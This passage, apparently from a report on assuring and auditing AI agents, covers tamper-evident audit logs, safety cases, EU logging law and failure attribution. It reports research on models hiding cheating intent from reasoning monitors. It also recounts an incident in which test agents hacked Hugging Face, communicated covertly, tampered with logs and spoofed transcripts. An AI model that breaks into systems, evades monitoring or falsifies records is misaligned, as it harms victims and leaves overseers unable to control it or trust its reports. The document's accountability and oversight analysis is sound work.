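| Authority continuity | An entitled person approved what the company actually deployed, after seeing the evidence | The finance director signs before the trial, or approves a version with a lower payment limit |

Some differences between a trial and real use are deliberate, such as connecting the agent to a dummy bank in the trial and to the real one afterwards. Azarang therefore wants the company to list in advance what must match, such as the model and its instructions, and what may differ. Without this list, the company would have to either reject every release because of the deliberate differences or ignore all differences and reject none.

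The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They cover whether the evidence belongs to the release, not how strong it is, so a trial of three invoices could satisfy all of them. Azarang also says that the authority check covers the order and scope of the approval, not whether the approver thought about it.

Most companies could not apply the test using their platforms' ordinary records, because Azarang's survey found no platform that recorded the necessary fingerprint by default. He read vendors' documentation for 20 platforms that build and deliver software and 27 that run models or agents. He checked whether each platform recorded a fingerprint of the software or model file, approvals, the origin of what it delivered, and a fingerprint of the full configuration. He graded each item as recorded by default, as an option, or not at all.

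This produced 188 grades. A second pass redid all of them without access to the first, and Azarang kept a fingerprint of each web page so that others could tell whether it had changed. On the full configuration, the two passes agreed for all 20 delivery platforms and for 23 of the other 27. In the remaining four cases, the second pass's grade was stricter, and Azarang used that one.

Some platforms came close to identifying an agent's full configuration. Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, computes a fingerprint that covers the model's weights, system prompt and parameters, but not the settings of the software around it. Version numbers are more common, but they can miss important changes. On Vercel, a deployment cannot change after it is created, but a separate routing rule can send its requests to a different model, which would change the agent's behaviour without changing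 the version.

The study has limits. Azarang worked alone, and Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, produced both sets of grades from his written instructions. The study covers what vendors say their platforms record, which may differ from what they actually record. It also doesn't show how often a missing fingerprint has led to harm. The result may soon be out of date, and Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

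He also accepts that an ordinary fingerprint of the code is enough when the model version never changes, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools are fixed and the agent looks nothing up while it runs. The payments agent consults supplier records that clerks edit every day, so a fingerprint of its code isn't enough. The company would need to decide which of those edits could change the agent's behaviour enough to require a new trial.

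### Joining claims, argument and evidence

The matrix links evidence to a control but has no room to explain why the evidence is good enough. An assurance case provides that explanation in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and organisations in several other industries have since adopted them.

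One common format consists of a claim, which is a statement that could be false; evidence, which is a result or record; and an argument, which is the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

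A short case for the payments agent might start from the claim that wrong payees will cost the company no more than $13,500 a month on average. Four smaller claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About ten invoices a month would send money to the wrong account if there were no payee match | Clerks rechecked six months of invoices |
| The match stops at least 66% of them | It stopped 40 of 50 in the September trial |
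| The agent in use is the one from the trial | The two fingerprints are the same |
| No transfer can avoid the match | Engineers tried 20 ways around it, and all of them failed |

The argument is that the match misses at most 34% of the ten wrong payments a month, so at most about 3.4 get through, at $4,000 each. This assumes that the planted invoices were as hard to spot as real ones and that each fraudster is paid only once.

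The strongest counter-argument is against that last assumption. When a clerk wrongly confirms a fraudster's account, that account becomes the confirmed one for the supplier, and every later payment to it will pass the match. The supplier might send five invoices before noticing that it hasn't been paid, in which case the fraudster would receive $20,000 and the monthly loss could reach about $67,000. The trial could not have revealed this because it tested each planted invoice separately.

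Specialists call such an objection a defeater. The company can answer it by changing the system. For example, it could pay one invoice to a new account and hold the rest until the supplier confirms, through its old contact details, that the money arrived. Each successful fraud would then once again cost the company one payment. If the company doesn't change the system, it should raise the figure in the claim and ask the finance director whether she still accepts it.

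### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt this method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, according to Feakins and colleagues.

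DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, is one of the clearest public examples. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues praise the case's explicitness but doubt that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails, which is the problem of configurations again.

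The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had relied on it to deploy the model, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had. If the case was only exploratory research, some of the criticism is too demanding. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring evidence at an earlier stage. Under this proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

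The proposal makes sense because a model can do damage before it is released, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI had already applied a similar idea in August, when it held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend (announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). The September guidelines include live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express points out that they cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

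By November, OpenAI's practice covered more stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a further proposal, in which OpenAI's leaders suggested that every developer should prove it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this. They favour setting the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

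### Confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, making this criticism of safety cases. He expects writing one to harm researchers' thinking, because it puts them in the position of defending the model.

A reader on Redwood Research's blog replied that the framing matters little, since calling the document a "risk report" would not make a company much more willing to write about extreme dangers. That is probably true of what a company publishes, but the framing may still affect what its researchers notice. Someone asked to find ways to steal from the payments agent will probably think of more of them than someone asked to show that the agent is secure.

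Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has identified a real danger that safety engineers already know as "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They recommend that engineers identify hazards and collect evidence throughout a system's development, so that the case records decisions the evidence helped to shape. They compare this to aircraft, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions over many years and not just because they don't crash in tests. This helps only if the evidence can still change the design, and a team that starts its case a week before launch will probably use it to defend whatever it has built.

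Another remedy is to have someone argue the opposite. Barrett and colleagues began their review by trying to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the most important parts of the safety argument. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes some of this in the safety case, as a table of objections that shows which remain open. One open objection is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. The table makes it harder for authors to forget an objection they cannot answer, but they still have to think of the objection first. For the payments agent, an engineer who did not build the payee match could write the counter-case before the finance director signs.

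None of this helps if the evidence doesn't exist. Greenblatt argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that it will be hard to use known methods to gather enough evidence to rule out scheming in very capable models. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that behavioural tests alone can ever be enough when the stakes are high.

The payments company faces this problem on a smaller scale. To show from experience alone that the chance of losing $40 million is below one in 10,000 each month, it would need about 30,000 months, or 2,500 years, without such a loss. Its evidence that the risk is that low therefore has to come from the payment cap, which engineers can inspect and test directly.

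## Recording what the agent did and on whose authority

Engineers can inspect the payment cap at any time, but only a record made during a transfer can show whether the cap was applied to it. These records form the audit trail, a time-ordered log used to reconstruct what the agent did and what people approved. The company has to decide what to log before the agent starts work, because it cannot recover unrecorded details.

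### What one entry should hold

A computer's ordinary logs are of limited help. As Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, explains, an operating system's audit log shows which files a program opened or changed, but not which of the agent's actions those changes belonged to. A useful entry describes an action in terms that the payments manager would recognise. For one $4,000 transfer, it might look like this:

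| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 14 October 2026, 09:31:52 |
| Agent instance | "payments-agent", nightly run of 14 October, started by no other agent |
| Configuration | Fingerprint 7c1e…, the same as in the September trial |
| Instruction | "Pay all matched invoices due this week" |
| Authority | Payments manager, standing authority that expires on 30 November |
| Tool call | Send $4,000 to the account ending 4471, for invoice 20731 |
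| Result | The bank accepted the transfer and returned a reference number |
| Controls applied | Payee match: passed, because a clerk confirmed the account on 9 October (entry 47,650). Duplicate check: passed. Payment cap: passed |
| Approval | Required above $2,500. Request shown at 09:31:41, approved at 09:31:50 (entry 48,212) |
| Approver | A named clerk, from her own account |
| Previous entry | Hash b92d… |

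The authority row points to the person who must explain the transfer. The finance director can use the configuration and control names to look up the risk each control addresses and its latest test in the traceability matrix. An investigator can also see that the payee match relied on a decision made five days earlier, and can find who made that decision in entry 47,650.

The entry should also show when a control did not run. A blank beside "payee match" could mean that the check passed without comment, that someone had switched it off, or that the log never covered it. The entry should include the exact instruction too, because a manager who set a vague goal may later remember it as a precise one.

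Most logs record more about the software than about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that people did not exercise. The example entry shows that the clerk had the request on her screen for nine seconds, but not what the screen displayed or how many other requests were waiting.

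*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, similarly argues that records must show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence they had and when they could have intervened. Without this information, nobody can use the records to assess liability properly.

The log should also record failed actions. If the bank's system times out and the agent tries again, the company may pay twice, and a log of only successful calls would not show why.

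### Showing that someone changed an entry

People who might be blamed for a wrong payment have a reason to edit the log. A company can make such edits detectable with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint it uses for the agent's configuration. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns text of any length into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

The simplest method links the entries in a chain:

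1. The software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, and then computes the hash of the whole second entry, including the copied code.
3. It repeats this for every new entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. A checker recomputes all the hashes and compares the last one with a copy that somebody else has kept.

In symbols, hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function.

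Suppose a clerk changes the approver's name in entry 5,000 of 10,000. The hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in entry 5,001. She can correct the copy, but this changes the hash of entry 5,001, so she must also correct entry 5,002, and so on to the end. If she can rewrite all 5,000 later entries, the chain will be consistent again, and the only sign of the change will be that the last hash differs from the outside copy.

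The outside copy is therefore essential. If the company sends its latest hash to its auditor every night, nobody can secretly change yesterday's entries, but someone could still rewrite today's before the next hash goes out.

### A worked design and its costs

Zhang's system, PunkGo, replaces the chain with a Merkle tree, which makes single entries easier to check. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. The checker uses these to compute a root and compares it with the log's root.

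A tree of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The proof therefore needs at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes. With a chain, the checker would have to work through every later entry. The tree also lets a checker confirm that last month's log is the unaltered beginning of this month's.

Zhang tested the system on a desktop computer:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
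| Time to record an action that only reads, median | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Time to record any other action, median | About 1.3 milliseconds |
| Actions recorded per second | About 390 to 450 |
| Time to produce a proof from 10,000 entries, median | 19 milliseconds |

In one test, Zhang bypassed the system and altered the third of five entries in the database. The entry's new hash did not match the recorded one, so the check failed as intended.

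The timings come from nearly empty logs. If the payments agent made ten entries for each of its 10,000 monthly invoices, recording all 100,000 at 1.3 milliseconds each would take just over two minutes of computing a month. But when Zhang tried to test a log of that size, it proved impractical because the software reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry. Zhang expects that loading only the necessary hashes would solve this. Until somebody shows that it does, the figures support using the system for one person's agent but not for a busy finance department.

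### What an intact log does not prove

An unaltered entry may have been false from the start. When an agent runs a command, PunkGo checks the format of the agent's report but not whether the command had the reported result. An agent could record "payment sent" when the bank had refused the transfer, and the hash would protect the false entry. The company can reduce this problem by having the software that connects to the bank, rather than the agent, record the result.

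A log also doesn't show actions that were never recorded in it. Numbering the entries exposes a deletion from the middle, but if the payments agent found an access token for the bank, as the PocketOS agent did for its hosting account, it could send money without creating an entry. The company should therefore keep the bank's credentials inside the logging software, so that the agent can't send money any other way. It can also compare the log with the bank statement every day. If the statement listed 501 transfers and the log only 500, the company would know that a transfer was missing from the log.

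By design, PunkGo does not record the actions it refuses. In a test with 20 actions, it recorded the 15 that the agent had permission to take and none of the five it refused. For the payments agent, this would hide a refused attempt to send $400,000, which the payments manager would surely want to know about. In the sequence the paper describes, the system refuses a forbidden action before deducting anything from the agent's limited budget. This weakens Zhang's argument that agents are discouraged from probing the limits because each attempt uses up some of that budget. The company should want the optional extension that records refusals.

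Finally, someone with full control of the computer can stop the software, rewrite the database and build a new tree. Zhang excludes this attack from the design's guarantees. The company's own administrators may have this control, so the company cannot rely on the hashes alone. PunkGo can export its root for outsiders to keep, but does not yet publish it anywhere.

### Written reasoning as evidence

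Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and the company can log it with the tool calls. Engineers may find explanations in this text that are missing from the calls. If the agent paid an invoice twice and had written that "the first transfer appears to have failed", they would know where to look.

It is less certain that the note gives the real cause. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the action, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful in every detail.

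In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning faithfully reflects how they reach their answers. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

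OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that a second model caught much more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating.

Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the rates may have changed. Still, the results suggest that if an agent wrote that it was going to avoid an approval step, there is strong reason to investigate, but that the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it didn't intend to. At a disclosure rate of 25%, a model that used a hint would not mention it three times out of four.

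An investigator can often check the agent's written reasoning against the rest of the log. If the agent wrote "the bank details match those on file" but never opened the supplier's record during that run, the statement has no basis, whatever happened inside the model. Some developers provide only a summary of the reasoning, so the log should record whether it holds the original text.

Jenkins and colleagues add that explanations can support a legal duty only if they are faithful to the system's behaviour, suit their audience and are tied to someone's power to act. They also warn that an agent's confident account can encourage automation bias.

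### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are meant to help identify situations where the system may become dangerous or change substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

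The Act lets the provider decide most of what the logs contain. It sets specific requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Two other articles deal with keeping the logs:

- *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
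- *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers for the logs under their control. It also requires them to monitor the system in use.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period. These duties do not cover the company, but six months would be too short for it because a supplier may sue over an unpaid invoice years later. By then the company might have deleted the only record of who confirmed the fraudster's account.

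The deployer's duty covers only logs "under their control", which may be very few when a vendor runs the agent and holds the rest. A deployer that wants the vendor's logs has to ask for them in the contract.

Standards may eventually define more precisely what these records should contain. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026, when Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* that it was not yet finalised. DIN, the German standards body, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft.

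VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the standard. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight would each trigger a log entry. For errors, the log would include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, and whether the system alerted someone. The draft did not impose a fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and produce logs that are hard to combine.

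A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to Article 12. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal duty. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft entered public consultation on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

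### Complete records and privacy

A log that can explain every payment contains a lot of personal information. It may include a sole trader's home address, the text of her emails and her bank details, and it also shows how quickly each clerk works. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. Their example is a medical agent, whose mistakes could be catastrophic but whose audit trail may hold intimate details about patients.

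The company does not have to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, with different access and retention for each layer. For the payments agent, the layers might be:

| Layer | Contents | Who may read it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action record | Time, configuration, amount, control results and reference numbers | Payments manager, engineers and auditors | Seven years |
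| Identities | Names and full account numbers of suppliers, and names of approvers | Investigators, with the finance director's permission | Until claims over the payment expire |
| Full text | Emails, invoices and written reasoning | Investigators, for a particular incident | Six months, or until any investigation ends |

The periods are only illustrative, but the order seems right because the full text contains more irrelevant personal detail than the other records, and most of it will never be needed. An engineer who wants to know whether the duplicate check ran does not need to read a supplier's emails. Clerks' response times need similar care, so the payments manager can monitor the team's average and open an individual's times only when investigating a payment.

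The log should never contain passwords or access tokens, since anyone who could read it could then use them. Replacing an account number with its hash protects it only weakly, because an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing, and storing that value elsewhere, prevents this.

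Deletion conflicts with tamper evidence. If the company removes a supplier's name from an old entry, the hashes no longer match, just as if someone had falsified it. One answer is crypto-erasure, in which the company encrypts each supplier's details with a separate key and computes the hashes from the encrypted text. When it has to erase the details, it destroys the key, so nobody can read them but the hashes still match.

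Zhang proposes this method but has not implemented it. It works only if the company also deletes any unencrypted copies, such as those in email backups. Erasure also destroys evidence. An investigator could still see that the agent paid $4,000, but not whom it paid. The company should therefore suspend erasure for any payment under dispute, as far as the law allows. Zhang suggests that a legal duty to keep logs may override a person's request for erasure, but leaves the full legal analysis to others.

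Jenkins and colleagues sensibly propose judging such arrangements by whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. With a Merkle tree, the company could give the unpaid supplier the entry for its own invoice and a short proof that the entry is in the log, without revealing other suppliers' payments.

### Actions that cross company boundaries

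Even a perfect log covers only what the company can see. For the $4,000 transfer, the evidence might lie with five organisations:

| Organisation | What its records could show |
|---|---|
| The company | The instruction, the agent's tool calls and the clerk's approval |
| The agent's vendor | Instructions that it added to the agent, and recent changes to its software |
| The model developer | Which version of the model answered, and its original output |
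| The bank | Which account received the money, and when |
| The supplier | Whether it ever sent the change of bank details |

Even accurate records are of little use if nobody can match them with each other. The vendor's log might hold thousands of model calls from that morning, with nothing to connect any of them to invoice 20731. The company can create a reference number for each payment and require every system that handles the payment to record that number. The organisations should also state their time zones and synchronise their clocks so an investigator can put the events in order.

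A vendor may have reason to withhold or alter its logs, since they could be the best evidence against it if its software caused a loss. A company using the software could require the vendor by contract to keep its logs for as long as the company keeps its own, and to hand over the relevant entries within a few days of an incident. According to VDE, the draft logging standard would allow third parties access only if they had permission and could store the logs securely and delete them later, so the company would have to commit to secure storage and deletion in return.

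Hashes can prevent some disputes. PunkGo returns a receipt for each action, with the entry's number and hash. If the vendor's system did the same, the company could keep the receipts, and the vendor could not later change those entries without the company noticing. The vendor could also keep two versions of its log and show one to the company and the other to a regulator. The company and the regulator would discover this only if they compared the roots they had received. Zhang lists a public service for checking proofs across organisations as future work.

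How much of this the company can arrange depends on who governs the other agents, which is how Reid and colleagues distinguish their three tiers. The company can impose a log format on its own agents. In a shared marketplace, the operator could require every participant to log transactions in the same way. But an unknown agent that replies to an email in an open environment may keep no log, and its owner may never answer questions. The company can still keep the exact message its agent received, the address it came from and a record of what its agent did next. It may be worth keeping the full text of such exchanges for longer than six months, because the company cannot rely on anyone else to have a copy.

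## Reconstructing an incident and answering for it

These records may go unread until a payment goes wrong. Suppose that on 28 October the supplier asks why the company hasn't paid invoice 20731. According to the log, the agent sent the $4,000 on 14 October to the account ending 4471, but the supplier has never had that account.

The payments manager now has eight things to do:

1. Stop the agent, so that it cannot repeat the mistake.
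2. Preserve the records before anyone changes them.
3. Put the events in order.
4. Find which control failed or was missing.
5. Trace the failure to its risk in the matrix and to the control's owner.
6. Notify the people harmed.
7. Repair the damage and its cause.
8. Correct the matrix.

These steps overlap in practice. She should call the bank within minutes, for example, because it may still be able to freeze the fraudster's account.

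### One wrong transfer

The manager stops the agent before she knows whether it did anything wrong. Stopping it delays about 500 payments a day, but most of them can wait. It also prevents a second loss. The same supplier has another invoice due on 30 October, and the agent would have sent that money to the fraudster too.

An engineer copies the log, checks its hashes against the auditor's copy and suspends all scheduled deletions. He asks the bank and the agent's vendor to keep their records. He also saves a copy of the screen on which clerks confirm bank details, since the log doesn't record what the screen displayed. If somebody changed the screen before he saved it, the company might never learn what the clerk had seen.

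Using the payment's reference number, he then assembles a timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October, 15:20 | An email brings invoice 20731, with new bank details and a new phone number | Mail server |
| 8 October, 15:21 | The agent drafts the change of details, and the payee match holds the payment | Agent's log |
| 9 October, 11:02 | A clerk phones the number on the invoice | Phone records |
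| 9 October, 11:06 | She confirms the new account | Entry 47,650 |
| 14 October, 09:31:50 | A clerk approves the transfer after nine seconds | Entry 48,212 |
| 14 October, 09:31:52 | The agent sends $4,000 | Entry 48,213 and the bank |
| 28 October, 10:00 | The supplier reports that the money never arrived | Phone records |

For each control, the manager asks whether it ran and whether it would have stopped this payment if it had worked as intended. The software part of the payee match worked and held the payment. The clerk should then have called the supplier on the number already on file, but her screen showed only the invoice, so she called the number on it and reached the fraudster. The approver took only nine seconds on 14 October, but a slower approver would probably have seen nothing wrong either, because the fraudster's account was by then the one on file.

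The clerk contributed to the loss, but recording it as "human error" and retraining her would leave the next clerk with the same screen. The matrix lists the payments manager as the owner of the payee match, so the manager has to explain to the finance director why the screen left out the number that the procedure depends on.

The matrix also records that the finance director accepted about two wrong transfers a month, so one more loss doesn't prove that the control is worse than she believed. If the true average is two, five or more would occur in only about 5% of months, so five would be a good reason to doubt the estimate. But the cause of this loss matters more than the count. The false invoices planted in September all carried the suppliers' real phone numbers, so the trial never tested this trick.

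The manager tells the supplier what happened and pays the $4,000 it is still owed. She also has someone check every account that clerks have confirmed on the same screen, because other suppliers may not have noticed a missing payment yet. The engineers restore the old bank details and add the phone number on file to the screen. Before the agent restarts, the company repeats the trial with false phone numbers on some of the invoices.

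Finally, she adds the false phone number to the matrix as a cause of wrong payments, replaces the September result with the new one, and notes that any change to the screen will make the new result out of date. The finance director then has to decide again whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Finding the step that went wrong

This timeline has seven events, but an agent working on a long task can take hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision may cause the whole failure, and that tracing it by hand is expensive and gives inconsistent results. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can trace it instead.

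Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failed runs, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), each labeled with the decisive step, the earliest error that caused the failure. Given a log, a model must identify that step and the agent that took it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

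Identifying the agent behind a failure is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may take many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. An investigator who knew only that the payments agent was involved would have learned very little.

Accuracy has improved since then. *FALAT* (2026), a method published in June that follows how later steps depend on earlier ones, achieved these results on the two parts of Who&When:

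| Failed runs from | Right agent | Right step | Right step, best single model without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems generated by an algorithm | 68.0% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| Systems built by hand | 73.0% | 29.1% | 18.9% |

Newer models do not solve the problem by themselves. In October, *ReCast* (2026) reported tests in which models including GPT-5.6 Luna went through logs one step at a time. They found the right step in about 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs.

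Requiring an exact match with the labelled step may be too strict, since an investigator who starts two steps away from the error will probably find it. *DeFA* (2026) therefore also counts answers within one or three steps of the label, and notes that some runs in a newer benchmark have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models explain why each harmful step was wrong and what the agent should have done instead, which is closer to what an investigator needs.

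At these rates, a model can help investigators decide where to look first, but nobody should assign blame based on its output alone. Even perfect accuracy would not establish who is accountable for a failure. In the wrong transfer, the agent drafted a change of details as its instructions allowed, and the mistake came from a clerk and a badly designed screen. A tool that searches only the agent's steps could not find that mistake.

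### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and said that it had told law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers events from the disclosure onward). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

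Hugging Face, the victim, had good enough records to reconstruct what had happened inside its own systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It could tell that an AI agent was behind the attack but not which model powered it (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Only OpenAI had the records needed to identify the model.

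OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), traces most of the attack to one internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere. They also found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

The account is fairly frank about which controls failed. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but did not use it on these tests. People also missed warnings. In late May, one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance.

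During that July response, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which also cleared the agents' message board. Testing then resumed, and within days the agents had built another board. This illustrates why responders should preserve records before making repairs. The agents' own logs still held some of what they had written, but anyone who had read the board itself on 5 July might have realised that the problem was bigger than a broken service.

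METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate report with Redwood Research on the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked (noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs. The company noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so even a complete set of transcripts would have needed checking against other records.

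In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, an investigator writes that the team could map the overall story and get a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about some important topics, such as whether they knew their actions were unwanted. But the investigator expects such investigations to become harder. The team used AI models to help with its analysis, which was possible partly because it had no strong reason to think those models would sabotage the work.

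OpenAI was still reviewing why its staff had not responded sooner. According to Redwood Research, the investigators' report covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warnings in May. The report also concentrated on how the agents behaved, so it is of little use for establishing which managers knew what.

Access was also limited. The report says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access that the US agency that investigates transport accidents has after a crash. METR itself has called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months, to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the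 developer's planned fixes would remove the causes (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### Who OpenAI answered to

Publishing an account did not give OpenAI a forum to answer to, in Bovens's sense. Hugging Face had the best claim to be one, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm and chose not to sue (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). Instead he asked for the agents' full records and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026)), and no later agreement appears to be public. Without a lawsuit, Hugging Face had no way to compel OpenAI to answer its questions.

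Public bodies have more power. In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking answers (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande (2026), *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and its detection of unexpected behaviour (ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026)).

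The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but that it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

California wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but the injunction could well matter more than the money. So far, OpenAI has imposed the main consequences on itself, such as withdrawing the model from use and delaying its training runs.

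OpenAI also changed its procedures, promising clearer rules on when staff must report concerns, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

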